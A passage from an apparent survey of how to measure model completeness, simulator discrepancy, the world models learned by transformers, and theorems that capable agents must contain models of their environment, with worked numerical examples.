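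The second application uses 23,137 moves by people who were playing a game for the first time. Each player chose one of three options, and the task was to predict the choice. The model, the Poisson cognitive hierarchy, assumes that some players choose at random, others choose the best reply to random play, and more sophisticated players choose the best reply to a mixture of the less sophisticated ones. Fudenberg and colleagues scored it separately on three overlapping groups of games.

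For the third, they paid people online to make up sequences of eight coin flips that would pass for random. After removing participants who repeated themselves too often, they had 21,975 sequences from 471 people. The task was to predict the probability that the eighth flip was heads from the first seven. The better of the two models they tested, by Matthew Rabin and Dimitri Vayanos, assumes that people expect runs to end, so each flip they make up tends to differ from recent ones.

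| What the model predicts | Baseline error | Model's error | Irreducible error | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of a lottery (mean squared error) | 103.81 | 68.43 | 65.58 | 92% |
| First move, if no option is always worse than another (share wrong) | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 68% |
| First move, if cooperating would pay much more in total (share wrong) | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 68% |
| First move, if one option is clearly best against random play (share wrong) | 0.66 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 97% |
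| Eighth coin flip (mean squared error) | 0.25 | 0.2492 | 0.2441 | 14% |

Nearly all of prospect theory's large error comes from people valuing the same lottery differently, which a model that makes one prediction for everybody can't match. In the games, the hierarchy model has a higher error rate on one of two groups because play in that group is harder to predict, but its score is the same on both.

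The score for coin flips is the least certain. The model improves on the baseline by only 0.0008, and its error varied by about 0.0007 between the ten parts of the data. The lookup table is also slightly worse than the best possible rule, because it estimates 128 probabilities from limited data. This excess error is roughly 0.0016, and correcting for it would lower the score from 14 to about 11 per cent.

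It is still safe to conclude that the theory misses most of the pattern. Fudenberg and colleagues made a much smaller lookup table, with eight entries, that uses only the number of heads in the first seven flips. It scores 59 per cent. A table that uses only the last four flips scores 36 per cent. So there is plenty of regularity left for a better theory to capture, and some of it is simple.

### Inputs that nobody recorded

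A score of 1 means that no rule predicts better from the same inputs, but measuring something else could still improve the predictions a lot. For the forecaster with the faulty thermometer, the loss in predicting the next reading is 1 bit without any information and 0.939 bits with the best use of the latest reading, so a model that makes the best use of that reading scores 1. If the forecaster also has the two readings before it, the best possible loss falls to 0.914 bits, and the same model, making the same forecasts, scores only about 0.7. If somebody installs an accurate thermometer beside the faulty one, the best possible loss falls to 0.827 bits and the model's score to 0.35.

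Something similar happened with the lotteries when Fudenberg and colleagues sorted people into three groups by how they had valued five of the lotteries, and fitted prospect theory to each group separately. Knowing a person's group reduced the irreducible error from 65.58 to 55.45. Against this lower figure, the original version of the theory would score roughly 73 per cent instead of 92, although the comparison is inexact because the test data differ. The version with three groups scored 96 per cent. A better way of grouping people might reduce the irreducible error further.

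A low score is therefore a reason to look for a better theory with the existing data, and a high score is a reason to collect new kinds of data. The score depends on which cases are chosen, as the three groups of games show, so a theory that is nearly complete for one set of lotteries may not be for another.

### Models that can fit anything

A model can also reach a high score simply by being flexible. The lookup table is the extreme case, since it would be complete for any data and so explains nothing about these in particular. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang, in *How Flexible Is That Functional Form?*, test for this by fitting a model to made-up data. Their restrictiveness score is

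$$r = \frac{\mathbb{E}_f\big[d(\text{model}, f)\big]}{\mathbb{E}_f\big[d(\text{baseline}, f)\big]},$$

where $f$ is a randomly chosen pattern that the data might have followed and $d$ is the distance that remains after adjusting the model to fit that pattern as closely as it can. A model that can fit everything scores 0, and one that fits made-up data no better than the baseline scores 1.

Suppose a weather model has one adjustable number, the persistence of A, which applies equally to warm and cold days. Real weather could behave differently after warm days than after cold ones, so a made-up pattern consists of two probabilities, one for each kind of day, each drawn evenly from between 0 and 1. The baseline sets both at 1/2. The average squared distance from the pattern is 1/6 for the baseline and 1/12 for the model. Dividing the model's distance by the baseline's gives a restrictiveness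 of 0.5. A model with a separate number for each kind of day can match any pattern, so its restrictiveness is 0. Both models can fit the example weather perfectly, but a perfect fit is better evidence for the model with one number, because that model could have failed to fit.

The patterns can be restricted. For lotteries, Fudenberg and colleagues used only patterns in which people value a lottery somewhere between its two prizes and value it more when the prizes or odds are better. For games, they excluded patterns in which people often choose an option that is always worse than another.

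| Model | Adjustable numbers | Restrictiveness | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lotteries: prospect theory | 3 | 0.28 | 0.95 |
| Lotteries: disappointment aversion | 2 | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| Games: cognitive hierarchy | 1 | 0.992 | 0.436 |
| Games: best reply to random play, with errors | 1 | 0.970 | 0.727 |
| Games: cognitive hierarchy, with errors | 2 | 0.971 | 0.729 |

Prospect theory's success with two-outcome lotteries is less impressive than its completeness suggests, because the theory would have fitted most sensible patterns fairly well. It fits fewer patterns when lotteries have more outcomes. Its restrictiveness rises to 0.57 with three outcomes and 0.83 with six, so success there would be more impressive. The models of games fit real behaviour much better than made-up behaviour. Extending the simple model with errors to include several levels of sophistication adds almost nothing.

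The cognitive hierarchy model scores lower here than in the earlier study mainly because the task is different. In the earlier study it had to predict only each player's most likely move, but here it has to predict the probability of every move, with the error measured by log loss.

### A simulator and its discrepancy

Completeness is a single number, so it doesn't show where a model goes wrong. It also requires plenty of data. An engineer with a simulator and a dozen measurements needs a different method, especially if the simulator contains physical constants that the engineer wants to learn. In 2001 the statisticians Marc Kennedy and Anthony O'Hagan proposed one in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*. In a slightly simplified form, they write each measurement $z_i$ as

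$$z_i = \eta(x_i, \theta) + \delta(x_i) + \varepsilon_i,$$

where $\eta$ is the simulator, $x_i$ the conditions of the measurement, $\theta$ the unknown constants and $\varepsilon_i$ the measurement error. The remaining term, $\delta$, is the model discrepancy, the difference between reality and the simulator when its constants have their true values. It is a statistician's version of what Frigg and colleagues call structural model error.

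Kennedy and O'Hagan treat $\delta$ as an unknown function and estimate it together with $\theta$. They start with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over possible functions, usually chosen so that the gap is likely to be similar under similar conditions. They then use Bayes' rule to update this distribution with the measurements, which gives an estimate of the gap at every setting, with a margin of uncertainty.

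Jenný Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan showed what happens without this term in *Learning about Physical Parameters* (2014). They imagined a simple machine that turns effort $x$ into work. Their simulator ignores friction and gives the work as $\theta x$. The true work is

$$\frac{0.65\,x}{1 + x/20},$$

so the correct value of $\theta$, the machine's efficiency without friction, is 0.65. Friction takes a larger share as the effort increases, reaching a sixth of the work at an effort of 4.

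Suppose an engineer takes 11 measurements at evenly spaced efforts from 0.2 to 4, each with a typical error of 0.01. If the engineer assumes that the simulator is exact, the best estimate of $\theta$ is about 0.563, with a standard error of only 0.001, so the engineer is almost certain of a value that is badly wrong. Further measurements over the same range make this worse by shrinking the margin of error around the wrong value. With this estimate, the simulator also predicts 3.38 for the work at an effort of 6, when the true value is 3.00.

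Adding a discrepancy term removes the false certainty but raises another problem. Any error in $\theta$ can hide in $\delta$:

| Effort | True work | With θ = 0.65 | With θ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.182 | 1.300 − 0.118 | 1.000 + 0.182 |
| 4 | 2.167 | 2.600 − 0.433 | 2.000 + 0.167 |

Both combinations reproduce the machine's work exactly, so no number of measurements can distinguish them. Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan found that a flexible discrepancy term gave accurate predictions within the range of the data, but they recovered the true $\theta$ only when they also made realistic assumptions about the discrepancy. For example, an engineer who knows from physics, rather than from the measurements, that friction can only reduce the machine's work can reject 0.5 because it requires a positive discrepancy. Outside the measured range, the data barely constrain $\delta$, so predictions there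 depend heavily on such assumptions.

The discrepancy term therefore measures the gap in the simulator's predictions more reliably than it shows how much of that gap comes from a wrong constant and how much from a missing process. Someone who only needs predictions within the familiar range can ignore this split, but it matters for understanding how the machine works or using it under new conditions.

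### What has a good predictor learned about the system?

The same question arises for a neural network that predicts well but whose workings are hard to interpret. One way to investigate is to train it on an artificial system whose rules are known and check whether it has captured them. Vafa, Chen and colleagues did this with the streets of Manhattan in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024). They generated routes between the start and end points of real taxi rides and wrote each route as a series of compass directions. They trained transformers, the type of network behind most large language models, to predict the next direction.

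The networks' preferred next turn was legal nearly 100 per cent of the time, and a network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97 per cent of new trips. These results suggest that the networks had learned the city's layout, but legal next moves are weak evidence of that. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, without looking at the board, makes legal moves in more than 99 per cent of positions because columns are rarely full.

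A stricter test compares continuations further ahead. Two routes that reach the same junction, with the same destination, have led to the same state, so a network that had captured the map would allow the same continuations after both. It should allow different continuations after routes that lead to different states. This test applies the idea behind causal states to which futures are possible instead of how probable they are.

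| Routes used for training | Next turn legal | Routes to the same state treated alike | Continuations that distinguish two states correctly identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 100% | 10% | 20% |
| Shortest routes with varied traffic | 100% | 5% | 24% |
| Random walks | 100% | 50% | 100% |

Vafa and colleagues reconstructed the map that would best explain one network's routes, and it contained streets that ran in impossible directions or passed over other streets. Adding random errors at the same rate to correct routes gave a map much closer to the real one, so random errors don't explain these streets.

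The flaws had practical effects. The researchers sometimes replaced the network's choice with the legal turn to which it had given the lowest probability, as if a road were closed. The network trained on shortest routes completed 99 per cent of trips without these detours, 66 per cent when each turn had a 1 per cent chance of a detour, and 6 per cent when the chance was 10 per cent. The network trained on random walks, whose training data included far more of the ways a trip can go wrong, still completed 93 per cent of trips when half its turns were detours.

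*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) extended this approach to planets. Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, and Newton later explained them by a force that also governs many other motions. The study tested whether a network trained to predict orbits would also learn this force. The researchers simulated ten million sequences of positions, each from a different solar system, and used them to train a transformer with 109 million adjustable numbers. Its predictions for new solar systems accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in the planets' positions.

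Their test examines how the network generalises from a few examples. They made 100 small data sets in which the correct output depended only on the true Newtonian state, meaning the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. They trained a copy of the network further on each data set and examined its predictions for other orbits. If the network generalised according to the Newtonian state, the copies would have made similar predictions for orbits in similar states. Instead, they often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

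They also trained the network to predict the gravitational force on each planet, then searched for the formula that best matched its answers. The correct formula is

$$F \propto \frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two masses and $r$ is the distance between them. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, all wrong. In one, the force was proportional to $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$ and didn't depend on distance at all. A simple method that used the true states recovered Newton's formula every time.

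That comparison is a little unfair to the network. The simple method was given each planet's mass, while the network had to infer it from positions, and a planet's own mass barely affects its orbit when its sun is far heavier. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the network's predictions for our own solar system were still poor after the researchers rescaled the forces so that the masses no longer mattered. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose motions reveal both masses, and again found a wrong formula.

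Networks trained on the board game Othello almost always chose legal moves, but when they generalised to new tasks, they tended to treat two boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. This suggests that networks may learn a coarse-grained version of the board instead of its full state, keeping what is needed for the next move but losing differences that matter later.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from Stanford, attributes part of the failure with orbits to how the network received its data. The 2025 study had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each one an unrelated label. The network had to learn from the data which intervals were neighbours, and did so only roughly. A circular orbit became a blurred cloud in its internal map, which made it hard to work out a distance, let alone a force.

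Liu and colleagues therefore gave their networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers, and added small random errors during training so that the networks learned to correct for their own prediction errors. They then varied how many past positions a network could use. To see what each network had learned, they looked for weighted sums of its internal values that matched either the force or the dimensions of the ellipse. The table shows how much of the variation in each quantity the best weighted sum accounted for.

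| Past positions available | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 90% | 99.8% |
| 2 | 99.9% | about 90% |

A network given 100 positions apparently fits an ellipse and continues along it, as Kepler might have done. When the network is given only two, which are enough to determine the planet's position and velocity, it calculates something very close to Newton's force. Liu and colleagues conclude that a network's design determines which kind of model it learns. Their evidence is weaker than the 2025 test in one respect, because finding the force among a network's internal values doesn't show that the network would use it in a new task. Their simulation was also simpler, with a single planet and a sun whose mass never changed.

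The networks given more past positions also made better long-range forecasts, because fitting an ellipse to many points averages out small errors. For one planet and a fixed sun, the ellipse, the direction of travel and the planet's place on the ellipse determine its entire future, so Kepler's description is complete by the predictive standard. That description would fail if a second large planet pulled the first off its ellipse, but Newton's law would still apply. Liu and colleagues speculate that a network that has learned the force would predict such unfamiliar cases better.

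## How closely must an agent model its environment in order to act well?

Unlike the networks trained on orbits, which only made predictions, an agent also acts. A better forecast helps it only if it changes what the agent does. Someone who takes an umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above 30 per cent will take it whether the chance is 60 or 90 per cent. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that robots could do without models, because the world is its own best model and a robot can keep looking at it.

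### Enough responses for the disturbances

In 1956 the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby published the law of requisite variety, which limits how steady any regulator, or control system, can keep an outcome despite disturbances. Suppose a disturbance sets a pointer to a number from 0 to 5, and the regulator, which sees the number, can then subtract 0, 2 or 4. By subtracting as much as it can without going below zero, it keeps the pointer at 0 or 1. No regulator with three responses can do better, because each response turns different disturbances into different readings. At most three disturbances can therefore end at the same reading, one for each response, so six disturbances lead to at least two readings.

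In bits, let $D$ be the disturbance, $R$ the response and $Z$ the outcome. As long as each response turns different disturbances into different outcomes,

$$H(Z) \;\ge\; H(D) - I(D;R) \;\ge\; H(D) - H(R).$$

The first inequality holds because the response and the outcome together determine the disturbance. If the six disturbances are equally likely, $H(D)$ is 2.585 bits. Three responses have an entropy of at most 1.585 bits, so at least 1 bit of uncertainty about the outcome remains.

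Ashby's law compares the first and last terms. The middle term shows that the regulator also needs information about the disturbance. A regulator that picks its responses by rolling a die has plenty of variety but doesn't steady the pointer at all. For each bit of uncertainty a regulator removes from the outcome, it needs at least one bit of information about the disturbance.

The law doesn't apply when a single response absorbs many disturbances. A cellar stays at about the same temperature all year without a thermostat because the earth around it evens out changes in the outdoor temperature. Even where the law applies, the regulator may need very little information. In the pointer example, it has to detect whether the number is in the lowest, middle or highest pair, but not where disturbances come from or what the next one will be.

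### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, presented a theorem that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be isomorphic with the system it regulates. They concluded from this that a living brain, so far as it regulates successfully and efficiently for survival, must learn by forming models of its environment.

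In their set-up, the system is in one of several states, each with a fixed probability. The regulator picks a response to the state, possibly at random, and the state and response together determine the outcome. The most successful regulator is the one that minimizes the outcome's entropy.

Suppose the outcome is "warm" 70 per cent of the time and "cold" 30 per cent, and in one state the regulator's response sometimes leads to warm and sometimes to cold. If always choosing the warm response in that state changes the overall split to 80 and 20, the entropy falls from 0.881 to 0.722 bits. Moving probability from a less common outcome to a more common one always lowers the entropy, so the best regulator never lets one state lead to different outcomes. If several responses to a state give the same outcome, the simplest such regulator uses only one of them, so it has one fixed response for each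 state, $r = h(s)$. Conant and Ashby call this mapping a model.

In 2021 John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, pointed out that Conant and Ashby's theorem shows only that the regulator doesn't act at random, and *General agents need world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) repeats his criticism. The mapping may even be constant. If closing a valve stops the flow in a pipe whatever the pressure, a regulator that always keeps the valve closed is perfectly successful, and by their definition it is a model of the pressure.

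The mapping also needn't be an isomorphism, since the pointer's regulator gives the same response to 4 and 5. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Law of Regulatory Models* describes the regulator as having a homomorphic representation of the system, but the theorem doesn't establish the commuting condition this requires, because $h$ includes no rule for how the simplified states change. Low entropy is also an odd definition of success, because a heating system that keeps a house at exactly 5 degrees scores as well as one that keeps it at 20.

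In Wentworth's repair, the regulator no longer sees the system's state $S$, only some evidence $X$ about it, and it must decide what to remember before it learns which task it will face. Suppose a gardener's morning reading puts the chance of rain at 20, 60 or 90 per cent. If the only task is to bet on rain or no rain at even odds, the gardener needs to remember only whether rain is more likely than not, and does not need to distinguish 60 from 90 per cent. But if the afternoon might also bring a bet worth taking only when rain is more than 75 per cent likely, the gardener must remember which of the two it was.

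If the possible tasks are varied enough, any two readings that give different probabilities call for different actions in at least one task. The smallest memory $M$ that always allows the best action must then hold the whole probability distribution over the system's states, up to a relabelling:

$$M(X) \cong P(S \mid X).$$

Such a memory is a model in a much fuller sense than a list of responses is. However, the variety of tasks makes this memory necessary, and a regulator with a single task may still need to remember almost nothing.

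### Reading a model off an agent's choices

Wentworth's result is about what an agent must remember about the present state. Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind ask whether a capable agent must also know how its environment changes. Their environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always sees which one it is in. Each action leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent is a fixed rule that turns a goal and the history so far into the next action.

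The simplest goals are to be in a certain state, or to take a certain action there, either now, at the next step or eventually. More complex goals combine these in sequence or as alternatives. A maintenance robot might have to repair a machine through a fixed series of steps, or find an engineer and raise the alarm. The depth of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. An agent has a failure rate of $\delta$ if, for every goal up to some depth, its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. If the best possible robot would succeed 60 per cent of the time, a robot with a failure rate of 0.1 must succeed at least 54 per cent of the time.

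Suppose we want to know the probability $p$ that pulling a lever opens a door. We can give the agent a goal with two alternatives:

- Press the green button, then pull the lever ten times, with the door opening at most $k$ times.
- Press the red button, then pull the lever ten times, with the door opening more than $k$ times.

The first button commits the agent to one alternative, so we don't have to watch it pull the lever. If $p$ is 0.3, the chance of at most two openings is 0.38 and the chance of at most three is 0.65. A perfect agent therefore presses red when $k$ is 0, 1 or 2, and green when it is 3 or more. From this change from red to green alone, we can infer that $p$ is between about 0.26 and 0.36. With 1,000 pulls, the range would be about 0.001 wide.

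An imperfect agent may choose the worse alternative when the two are nearly equal. If we know only that its failure rate is at most 0.2, the same switch shows that $p$ is between 0.24 and 0.38. Richens and colleagues prove that for goals of depth $n$, the error of the recovered probability $\hat p$ satisfies

$$|\hat p - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

A goal with $N$ attempts has a depth of $2N+1$, because the first button counts as one subgoal and each attempt as two. For $p = 0.3$, the bound gives these maximum errors:

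| Attempts | Depth of the goal | Failure rate 0 | Failure rate 0.2 | Failure rate 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21 | 0.145 | 0.162 | 0.458 |
| 100 | 201 | 0.046 | 0.051 | 0.145 |
| 1,000 | 2,001 | 0.014 | 0.016 | 0.046 |

Even an agent that achieves only a tenth of the highest possible success rate must contain accurate transition probabilities if it does so for long enough goals. We can recover the whole table of these probabilities by repeating the procedure for every state, action and next state.

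In the earlier example of a camera that "infers" sleepiness, an analyst supplied all the interpretation. That objection is weaker here, because the same procedure works for every agent and environment that meet the conditions, and it uses only the agent's choices as evidence. But Richens and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't show that the agent uses the model to plan, or that it knows anything in a deeper sense. A huge table listing an action for every goal and history would also contain the model.

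The goals in the proof also test knowledge of the transition probabilities almost directly. An agent that can win bets on every probability in its world must have those probabilities in some form, and the theorem makes this precise. But competence at everyday tasks is weaker evidence that an agent has a full model.

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents were trained on 500 to 10,000 steps of random movement. The table gives the average error of the recovered probabilities.

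| Training steps | Depth 10 | Depth 50 | Depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

The agents failed completely at some goals and so didn't meet the theorem's condition, but the procedure still worked well for agents with enough training. However, each agent already planned with a learned table of transition probabilities. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can recover a model an agent already has, but it doesn't show that agents trained without one develop it.

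The errors also stop falling as the goals get longer, probably because the remaining error is the agents' own. An agent that takes 10,000 random steps observes each combination of state and action about 100 times. Estimating a probability of 0.2 from 100 observations gives an average error of about 0.03, close to the final figure in the table.

### Why immediate goals are not enough

An agent that pursues only immediate goals doesn't need such a model. Suppose one lever opens a door with probability 0.6 and another with probability 0.3, and the goal is for the door to be open at the next step. A perfect agent pulls the first lever. That would also be an optimal choice if the probabilities were 0.9 and 0.1, or 0.5 each. The agent's choice therefore shows that the first lever is at least as likely to open the door as the second, but not how likely either is to open it.

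Richens and colleagues prove that even perfect choices of this kind can't be used to bound any single transition probability. Longer goals reveal more because the probability determines how many successes to expect, and the agent has to compare that number with a series of thresholds.

### Agents that randomise or see only part of the world

The original theorem covers only agents that never act at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to agents that do, provided that their failure rate is below 1/2. An agent that knows nothing about its environment can keep its failure rate to 1/2 or less by tossing a coin to choose between the two buttons, because this always gives it at least half the best possible chance of success. The extended theorem's bound on the error is also looser, rising from 0.016 to 0.022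 for $p = 0.3$, 1,000 attempts and a failure rate of 0.2.

Cifuentes also simplifies the goals. A goal such as "at most three openings in ten pulls" covers 176 sequences of results, and the number grows very quickly with more pulls. His goals have only two alternatives, such as the door opening $r$ times in a row or staying shut $m$ times in a row. If $p$ is 0.3, a perfect agent would prefer to aim for three failures in a row (probability 0.343) over one opening (0.3), and for one opening over four failures in a row (0.240). Those two choices show that $p$ is between 0.276 and 0.318. Richens and colleagues had used goals of this kind in their experiment. Cifuentes proves that with goals of depth $n$, the error shrinks in proportion to $\log n / n$.

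His other extension covers agents that can't see the true state. The theorem holds even if every state looks the same to them. The goals have no time limit, so an agent that wanders at random will eventually pull the lever as often as required, and no other way of moving gives a better chance of success. The only decision that matters is which button to press first, and the better choice still depends on $p$.

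This works only because the goals refer to the true states, so the agent can achieve a goal without ever finding out that it has. If the goals referred to observations and every state looked the same, an agent could be perfect without knowing any of the probabilities. Cifuentes adds that the result might also fail if the agent had to achieve its goals quickly.

In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) does use goals that refer to observations. Each test is a bet on whether some event will be observed after a given series of actions. The agent's regret is the share of the best possible chance of success that it gives up. If the event has a probability of 0.9, always betting against it gives a regret of 0.89, so an agent with a regret of 0.05 on such bets can be wrong only about 6 per cent of the time. If the probability is 0.51, always making the wrong bet gives a regret of 0.04,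 so low regret is almost no evidence of what the agent knows.

Nayebi requires low regret only on average, whereas the other two results require competence at every goal used in the proof. This condition is more realistic, but it weakens the bound on the error. Even when the agent sees everything, part of the bound no longer shrinks as the goals get longer, because an agent with low average regret may be badly wrong about a few transitions.

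An agent that sees only part of the world needs to predict the observations in the tests well, but it doesn't need the transition probabilities of the hidden states. These predictions are close to what Barnett and Crutchfield's smallest predictive model contains. Bets at even odds show only whether each event is more likely than not. For example, Nayebi describes two worlds, each with four hidden states, where the best bets are always the same but the probabilities differ.

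To recover the probabilities, Nayebi lets the agent choose between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning, and then varies that chance. With $K$ evenly spaced lotteries and an average regret of $\bar\delta$, the root-mean-square error is at most

$$\sqrt{2\bar\delta + \frac{1}{4K^2}}.$$

For a perfect agent, this is 0.5 with one lottery and 0.05 with ten. An average regret of 0.01 raises the figure for ten lotteries to 0.15.

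Low regret also requires memory. Suppose two histories end with the same observation, but some event has a probability of 0.9 after one and 0.1 after the other. An agent that treats both histories alike wins 50 per cent of its bets on average when it could win 90 per cent, which is a regret of 0.44.

### What the goals never test

Richens and colleagues can recover the whole table of transition probabilities only because the agent's goals test every entry in it. Nayebi notes that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test. The farmer who cares only about warmth can ignore whether today is wet, however skilled he is.

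An agent's model can also miss rare events. If a transition has a probability of 0.001, then with 1,000 attempts and a failure rate of 0.2, the model's error can be as large as 0.0011, which is more than the probability itself, so the agent may treat the event as impossible. This could be a serious gap if the event is a disaster that the tested goals don't depend on.

An agent can also pursue any goal in an unchanging environment without knowing which of two simultaneous events causes the other. Suppose a boiler overheats and an alarm rings in the same time step. The agent needs the probability of each combination to plan, but not the direction of causation. The direction matters if somebody disconnects the alarm. In 2024 Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved that an agent able to adapt to enough changes of this kind must have learned a causal model.

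An agent can know how likely each action is to produce each outcome and still not know what would have happened if it had acted differently. Suppose that two levers each open a door half the time, and the agent pulls the left one and the door stays shut. If a single hidden coin toss decides whether both levers work, the right one would have failed too. But the levers may work on opposite sides of the coin, and then the right one would have opened the door. Each lever's probability of working is the same in either case, so an agent could plan perfectly without knowing which is true. Nayebi proves that perfect performance on the tests doesn't generally settle such questions.

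### Worlds that are always bigger than the agent

The theorems also imply that an agent too small to hold the required model can't be competent at every goal. The 12-switch world has 4,096 states, so a full table of transition probabilities has about 16.8 million entries for each action. If the entries follow no pattern, an agent with much less memory than the table needs must fail at some of the goals.

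According to the big world hypothesis, which Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton set out in 2024, agents are normally in this position. A small agent may do best to keep adapting its model to its current circumstances. Suppose a forecaster moves from town to town and can remember only one number, the probability that tomorrow's weather, warm or cold, will be the same as today's. It is 0.9 in half the towns and 0.1 in the rest. The best fixed number is 0.5, with which the forecaster loses 1 bit a day. A forecaster who stays in each town long enough to learn the local value loses little more than 0.469 bits a day, with the same amount of memory.

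Researchers often study this problem by limiting an agent's memory or computing power. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) instead describes a setting designed so that every agent is too small, whatever its capacity. It places the agent inside its environment, as the containment argument does, and makes the environment a computation that can simulate any other.

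One such environment is John Conway's Game of Life, a cellular automaton on an infinite two-dimensional grid, where each cell has eight neighbours. An agent in this setting is a finite-state machine that occupies a limited region of the grid. Some of its cells receive input, some produce output and the rest hold its internal state. An agent with $m$ internal cells has at most $2^m$ internal states, while the grid around it has infinitely many possible states. Each step of the agent may also take many steps of the grid, so the agent can't follow its environment at full speed or in full detail.

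### Interactivity

Lewandowski and colleagues propose a measure of how well such an agent keeps adapting, which they call interactivity. They define the agent's behaviour as the sequence of its inputs and outputs. Let $b_{\text{past}}$ be its behaviour so far and $b_{\text{future}}$ its behaviour over the next $T$ steps. Interactivity is

$$\mathbb{I}_T = K(b_{\text{future}}) - K(b_{\text{future}} \mid b_{\text{past}}),$$

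where $K(x \mid y)$ is the length of the shortest program that outputs $x$ when given $y$. This is the counterpart of predictive information for a single record. For the next 1,000 steps of a behaviour with one binary symbol per step, the approximate values are:

| Behaviour | Bits to describe the future | Bits if the past is given | Interactivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | near 0 | near 0 | near 0 |
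| New coin tosses | 1,000 | 1,000 | near 0 |
| A patternless string of 1,000 bits, repeated forever | 1,000 | near 0 | 1,000 |

To score well, behaviour has to be complicated but predictable from the past. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that capacity limits the score. If an agent has capacity $C$, the highest interactivity it can achieve satisfies

$$\alpha C - O(1) \;\le\; \max \mathbb{I}_T \;\le\; C + O(1)$$

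for some fraction $\alpha$ below 1, where $O(1)$ stands for a constant that doesn't depend on the agent. For the lower limit, they describe an agent that uses part of its capacity to store its history and the rest to search for behaviour with a high score. For the upper limit, they argue that an agent can't generate behaviour more complex than itself.

The argument for the upper limit doesn't account for inputs, which are part of behaviour but which the agent doesn't generate. Suppose the surroundings repeatedly play a patternless million-bit tape to an agent with only a few bits of memory. After the tape has played once, the past predicts the next million steps completely, but describing those steps from scratch takes about a million bits. The interactivity is therefore about a million bits, far above the agent's capacity. The upper limit holds only if the constant is large enough to cover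 the contents of the surroundings, but then it reveals little about the agent. The problem doesn't arise if the agent observes only its own actions.

Lewandowski and colleagues also propose that interactivity measures a capability for continually adaptive behaviour. They call this a thesis instead of a hypothesis because it is speculative and philosophical. A machine that replays a stored string forever (last row of the table) gives a reason to doubt the thesis, because it has high interactivity but never learns anything.

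No program can calculate interactivity in general, because it depends on Kolmogorov complexity. For experiments, Lewandowski and colleagues replace it with a comparison of prediction errors. One predictor stops learning at the start of the test and another continues, and the score is the first one's total squared error minus the second one's. If the squared errors over three steps are 1, 4 and 9 for the first predictor and 1, 2 and 2 for the second, the score is $14 - 5 = 9$. They prove that an agent that stops learning is not optimal by this score. This is true almost by definition when the second predictor also stops learning, because the two errors are then equal and the score is zero.

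Their experiment has no outside world. At each step the agent produces a list of 1,000 numbers, and a linear predictor tries to forecast the numbers that follow using only weighted sums of the current ones. The agent must choose sequences that the predictor can forecast only by continuing to learn. The researchers compared two kinds of many-layered network for the agent. One used only weighted sums, while the other also applied a nonlinear step that sets negative values to zero.

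The linear network kept its score up by producing gradually changing waves. The nonlinear network's score collapsed, and its actions had no pattern that the predictor could learn. Making the linear network wider helped slightly, and making it deeper helped much more. Extra layers don't let a linear network represent any new functions when the existing layers are wide enough, so depth probably helps by letting the network change faster.

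Because the predictor was also linear, the result may depend partly on how well the two networks matched. A nonlinear predictor might have predicted a nonlinear network's actions. The experiment also doesn't show how well either network would keep up with changes it didn't cause.

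## Can we measure how well an agent and its environment model each other?

People who cut across a lawn gradually wear a path into it, which shows where they walk and makes other people more likely to walk there too. If a model needs a user who takes it to represent something, the path is a model of the walkers only when somebody treats it that way, such as a gardener deciding where to lay paving stones. Attempts to measure how well an environment "models" an agent usually drop this requirement and count the traces the agent leaves or the ways the environment responds to it.

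When the environment is another person, researchers can ask each partner about the other and check the answers, as Dillenbourg and colleagues did. An environment such as a lawn can't answer questions, so measures for these cases rely on statistics, energy or survival.

### Two shares of the same information

Mutual information is an obvious place to start, but it is symmetric, as Still, Sivak and colleagues (2012), in *The thermodynamics of prediction*, point out. Knowing the agent's state removes exactly as many bits of uncertainty about the environment as the other way round, so the number can't show which of them models the other. Dividing it by the entropy of each side gives two different numbers. If $M$ is the agent's state and $E$ the environment's, they are

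$$\frac{I(M;E)}{H(E)} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{I(M;E)}{H(M)}.$$

In the weather example, today's weather has an entropy of 2 bits, one for feature A (warm or cold) and one for feature B (wet or dry). An agent whose only bit copies A shares 1 bit of information with the weather. The agent therefore captures half of the information in the environment's state, while the environment's state fully determines the agent's.

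The second number is 1 because the agent contains only a copy of A. It doesn't mean that the weather has a perfect model of the agent. If the agent also tossed a coin and stored the result, this share would fall to 1/2, although the agent would hold as much information about the weather as before.

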